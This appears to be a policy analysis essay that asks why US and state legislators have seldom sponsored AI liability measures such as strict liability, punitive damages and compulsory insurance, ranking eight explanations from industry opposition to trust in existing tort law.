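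Voters don't seem to be the obstacle. According to Miller, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed the Illinois shield, told WIRED that his group had asked people in the state whether AI companies should be exempt from liability. He said 90% were against it, though asking about an exemption tends to encourage people to say no. In California, *Poll*, published by the advocacy group AIPI, found that 65% of voters supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it. The bill combined safety duties with liability, so the result can't show which part they supported.

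Other polls asked about regulation more generally. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% of voters want companies to prove their systems safe before release. None of these figures measures support for strict liability over negligence, for punitive damages or for compulsory insurance. But they suggest that a legislator who sponsored a liability bill would have more to fear from donors than from voters.

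### Victims nobody can name yet

The people whom an AI-designed pathogen would kill can't testify at a hearing or lobby for a bill, because they don't know who they are. This may explain why most liability bills focus on people who have already been harmed. Senator Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act at a hearing where three parents testified about children whom chatbots had harmed. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists 12 organisations that endorsed the bill, several of which represent parents or campaign for children's safety. Senator Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. Even Encode AI, an AI safety group, argued for the bill by citing Congress's mistakes with social media and didn't mention catastrophes.

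Within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, two senators had introduced a bill, but it covered only hacking, the kind of harm that had just happened. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Trahan's CLAIM Act as another response to hacking by AI agents. At the September hearing, Hawley spoke of agents that crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk. Weil wants courts to use small accidents to charge developers for much larger risks, but in Congress a small accident mainly led to proposals about more accidents of the same kind.

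California, New York and Illinois all legislated about catastrophes that nobody had suffered, so the lack of victims can't fully explain why liability bills found few sponsors. But those laws rely on officials, who can enforce a reporting duty without an injured person. A sponsor of a liability bill usually promises to compensate someone. For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, the sponsor can promise only better incentives, which is probably a harder case to make to voters.

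### Trial lawyers and their opponents

Lawyers who represent injured people have an interest in wider liability, and the American Association for Justice lobbies for them. In a statement for a Senate forum on AI in late 2023, the association asked Congress to protect people's right to sue AI companies, preserve state law, ban forced arbitration and deny AI companies immunity under Section 230. It did not ask for strict liability, wider punitive damages or compulsory insurance. It later endorsed the AI LEAD Act, which includes one strict liability claim. Its chief executive, Lipsen, also opposed a federal ban on state AI protections in *The House version of the "big, beautiful bill" would block consumer protections*.

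Most of these positions defend rights that victims already have. The association's examples were data breaches, biased hiring software and a woman trapped under a driverless car, all cases of the kind its members could bring every year. It objected to treating every self-driving car crash as a product liability case, because victims would find it harder to win. Lawyers who are paid from winnings have less reason to care about a catastrophe that may never lead to a lawsuit. Weil's punitive awards would be very large, but he has suggested that some of the money might go to someone other than the plaintiff, which would make the cases less attractive to lawyers. The association's statement doesn't discuss these proposals, so its members' lack of interest in them is an inference from how they are paid.

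Weil told Filan that statutes making liability easier to establish "almost never happen", because legislators who change tort law almost always limit liability. Wrongful death statutes are among the few exceptions. Business groups opposed the liability bills in Rhode Island and Illinois. Party affiliation only partly predicts support. Hawley is a Republican, and his bill with Durbin borrowed from a conservative group's model law, but Krishnan notes that Hawley's views put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

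### China and companies that might leave

Politicians openly express concern about falling behind China in AI. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Leading the Future argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would "open the door for China" to lead in AI (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025). President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and prefers voluntary commitments. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the "morally binding" accord that companies signed in September, saying they could simply stop being "morally bound".

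This argument applies to any law that costs developers time or money, including disclosure laws, yet New York still passed one, the RAISE Act, in a weaker form. The concern about China helps explain why many Republicans oppose new rules, but not why legislators who want new rules seldom choose liability. A likely presidential veto makes a federal bill harder to pass, but it hasn't stopped members of Congress from introducing bills.

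There is less reason to fear that companies will leave a state over liability than over safety rules. A developer could avoid a state's rule on how it trains models by training them elsewhere. But if it moved from California to Texas, people injured in California could generally still sue it unless it also stopped selling its model there.

### Disclosure is easier to write

A legislature needs some idea of the possible losses to set a sensible insurance minimum, and Weil's punitive damages depend on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It can require a company to publish a safety plan without knowing how dangerous the company's models are. If the difficulty of these estimates deters sponsors, the proposals that need the hardest ones should have the fewest. Punitive damages have no sponsors, and mandatory insurance has almost none.

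A legislature can adopt strict liability without estimating anything, so the difficulty of estimation does not explain why it found few sponsors. Rhode Island's 2025 bill set out most of its rule in a single phrase. Weil thought Californians could decide on strict liability by ballot because it was "a pretty straightforward yes or no question", though punitive damages would be harder to put to voters that way. AI was a ballot subject by November 2026, when voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

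Supporters of liability also present it as simpler than a safety code. In its summary of the AI LEAD Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee emphasises that the bill doesn't tell companies what steps to take. A safety code would have to do that, and legislators would have to keep it up to date. The difficulty of writing a bill is therefore a better explanation for the neglect of punitive damages and insurance than for the neglect of strict liability.

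### The belief that existing law is enough

Legislators who trust existing tort law would probably neither widen nor limit liability. The three disclosure laws seem to fit this pattern, since they all preserve existing claims. Illinois also did not pass the proposed liability shield. Hawley has said that his bill on AI agents applies "a fundamental principle of American law", that people are responsible for the damage they cause.

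Laws that preserve existing claims don't show whether legislators trusted the courts or just wanted to avoid a fight. A legislator who thought existing law inadequate would also want to preserve those claims, and doing so has no political downside. Opponents of new liability have also disagreed about existing law. NetChoice considered it sufficient, while Andreessen Horowitz denied that it already made developers liable. Existing law also can't explain why legislators neglected compulsory insurance, because tort law doesn't require a developer to be able to pay damages.

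### What AI safety groups asked for

Legislators often take up a bill because someone brings it to them. The Illinois disclosure law, for example, had the support of AI safety organisations and closely followed the laws in California and New York. In 2026 some advocates also spent effort defending existing liability against bills such as the Illinois liability shield, which Charlie Bullock of LawAI called a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

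Strict liability bills appeared in New York and Rhode Island, the two states where, according to Munis, Weil worked with lawmakers on bills. That is a small sample, but it suggests that a bill can find a sponsor when someone promotes it. The Future of Life Institute didn't publish the ARCH Act until July 2026, when most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions for the year.

Members of the incoming Congress who worry about AI catastrophes mostly favor measures other than liability. According to Crowell & Moring, Wiener, who won a seat in the House, proposes safety standards, independent checks, fines and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut their systems down, and Representative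 Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has a plan that does include AI liability rules, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

In 2024, Weil predicted that liability would look more attractive once politicians were seriously considering bans and pauses, because making companies pay for harm is a milder step. By late 2026 they were considering both, and new liability bills appeared that autumn. But the lawmakers most alarmed about catastrophe still preferred direct control. They may have concluded that a promise to make the developer pay sounds inadequate if AI could kill everyone. Weil responds that the developer should pay before the catastrophe, but that idea takes much longer to explain than a ban.

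### Faults in the proposals

Punitive damages for uninsurable risks would probably conflict with Supreme Court decisions, and legislators have little reason to spend years on a law that courts may refuse to apply. A large insurance mandate would require coverage that no insurer currently sells, so it could halt frontier development, an outcome few sponsors want. Legislators have hardly debated either proposal for frontier developers, so this explanation is an inference.

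Weil's forecast counts against this explanation. In 2024 he thought that changing punitive damages would be very difficult but that requiring insurance would not be "a big legislative lift". Two years later, the insurance proposal had done only slightly better than the punitive damages proposal. Ordinary drafting mistakes don't seem to matter much, since California's legislature passed SB 1047 with a definition that seemed to leave out cheaply modified copies of a model.

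### Ranking the explanations

Europe helps separate these explanations, because American super PACs and trial lawyers played no known part in its decisions. The European Commission still proposed fault-based rather than strict liability in 2022 and later withdrew even that proposal, while the EU extended product liability to software. Europe and the United States both had business opposition, no victims of an AI catastrophe, and a familiar body of product law to build on.

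Product liability drew support in both American parties. This counts against explanations that predict the failure of all new liability, such as fear of China, general hostility to lawsuits and trust in existing law. It is harder to say why product liability did so much better than punitive damages. Product liability has visible victims, familiar rules and fewer constitutional problems, and any of these could be the reason.

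| Rank | Explanation | What the record supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry opposition | Lawmakers weakened bills after companies objected; that it kept other bills from being written is an inference | Product liability found sponsors anyway |
| 2 | No victims yet | Liability bills mostly follow harms that have already happened | Three states legislated about catastrophes |
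| 3 | Safety groups' priorities | The disclosure laws match what the groups supported | The groups may ask only for what they think can pass |
| 4 | Faults in the proposals | Legal and practical barriers are serious for punitive damages and insurance; their effect on legislators is an inference | Strict liability has fewer such barriers |
| 5 | Ease of writing disclosure laws | The proposals that need the hardest estimates did worst | Strict liability needs no estimate |
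| 6 | China and companies leaving | Senators and donors say so openly | The argument didn't stop disclosure laws |
| 7 | Trial lawyers and their opponents | Statutes that widen liability are rare | The lawyers' main association endorsed the AI LEAD Act |
| 8 | Trust in existing law | New laws preserve existing claims; the motive is an inference | It can't explain the neglect of insurance |

The order of the first and third explanations is the most debatable. Safety groups' requests match the enacted laws more closely than anything else does. But the groups may have turned to disclosure because the governor vetoed SB 1047 after an industry campaign, in which case industry opposition partly shaped their priorities. The 2027 state sessions could help settle this, because legislators will have a finished strict liability bill, the ARCH Act, and an organisation to promote it. If the bill attracts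 sponsors in many states, the main problem was probably that too few people had asked for strict liability. If legislators decline it, or drop its strict liability rule after companies object, the case for ranking industry opposition first will be stronger.
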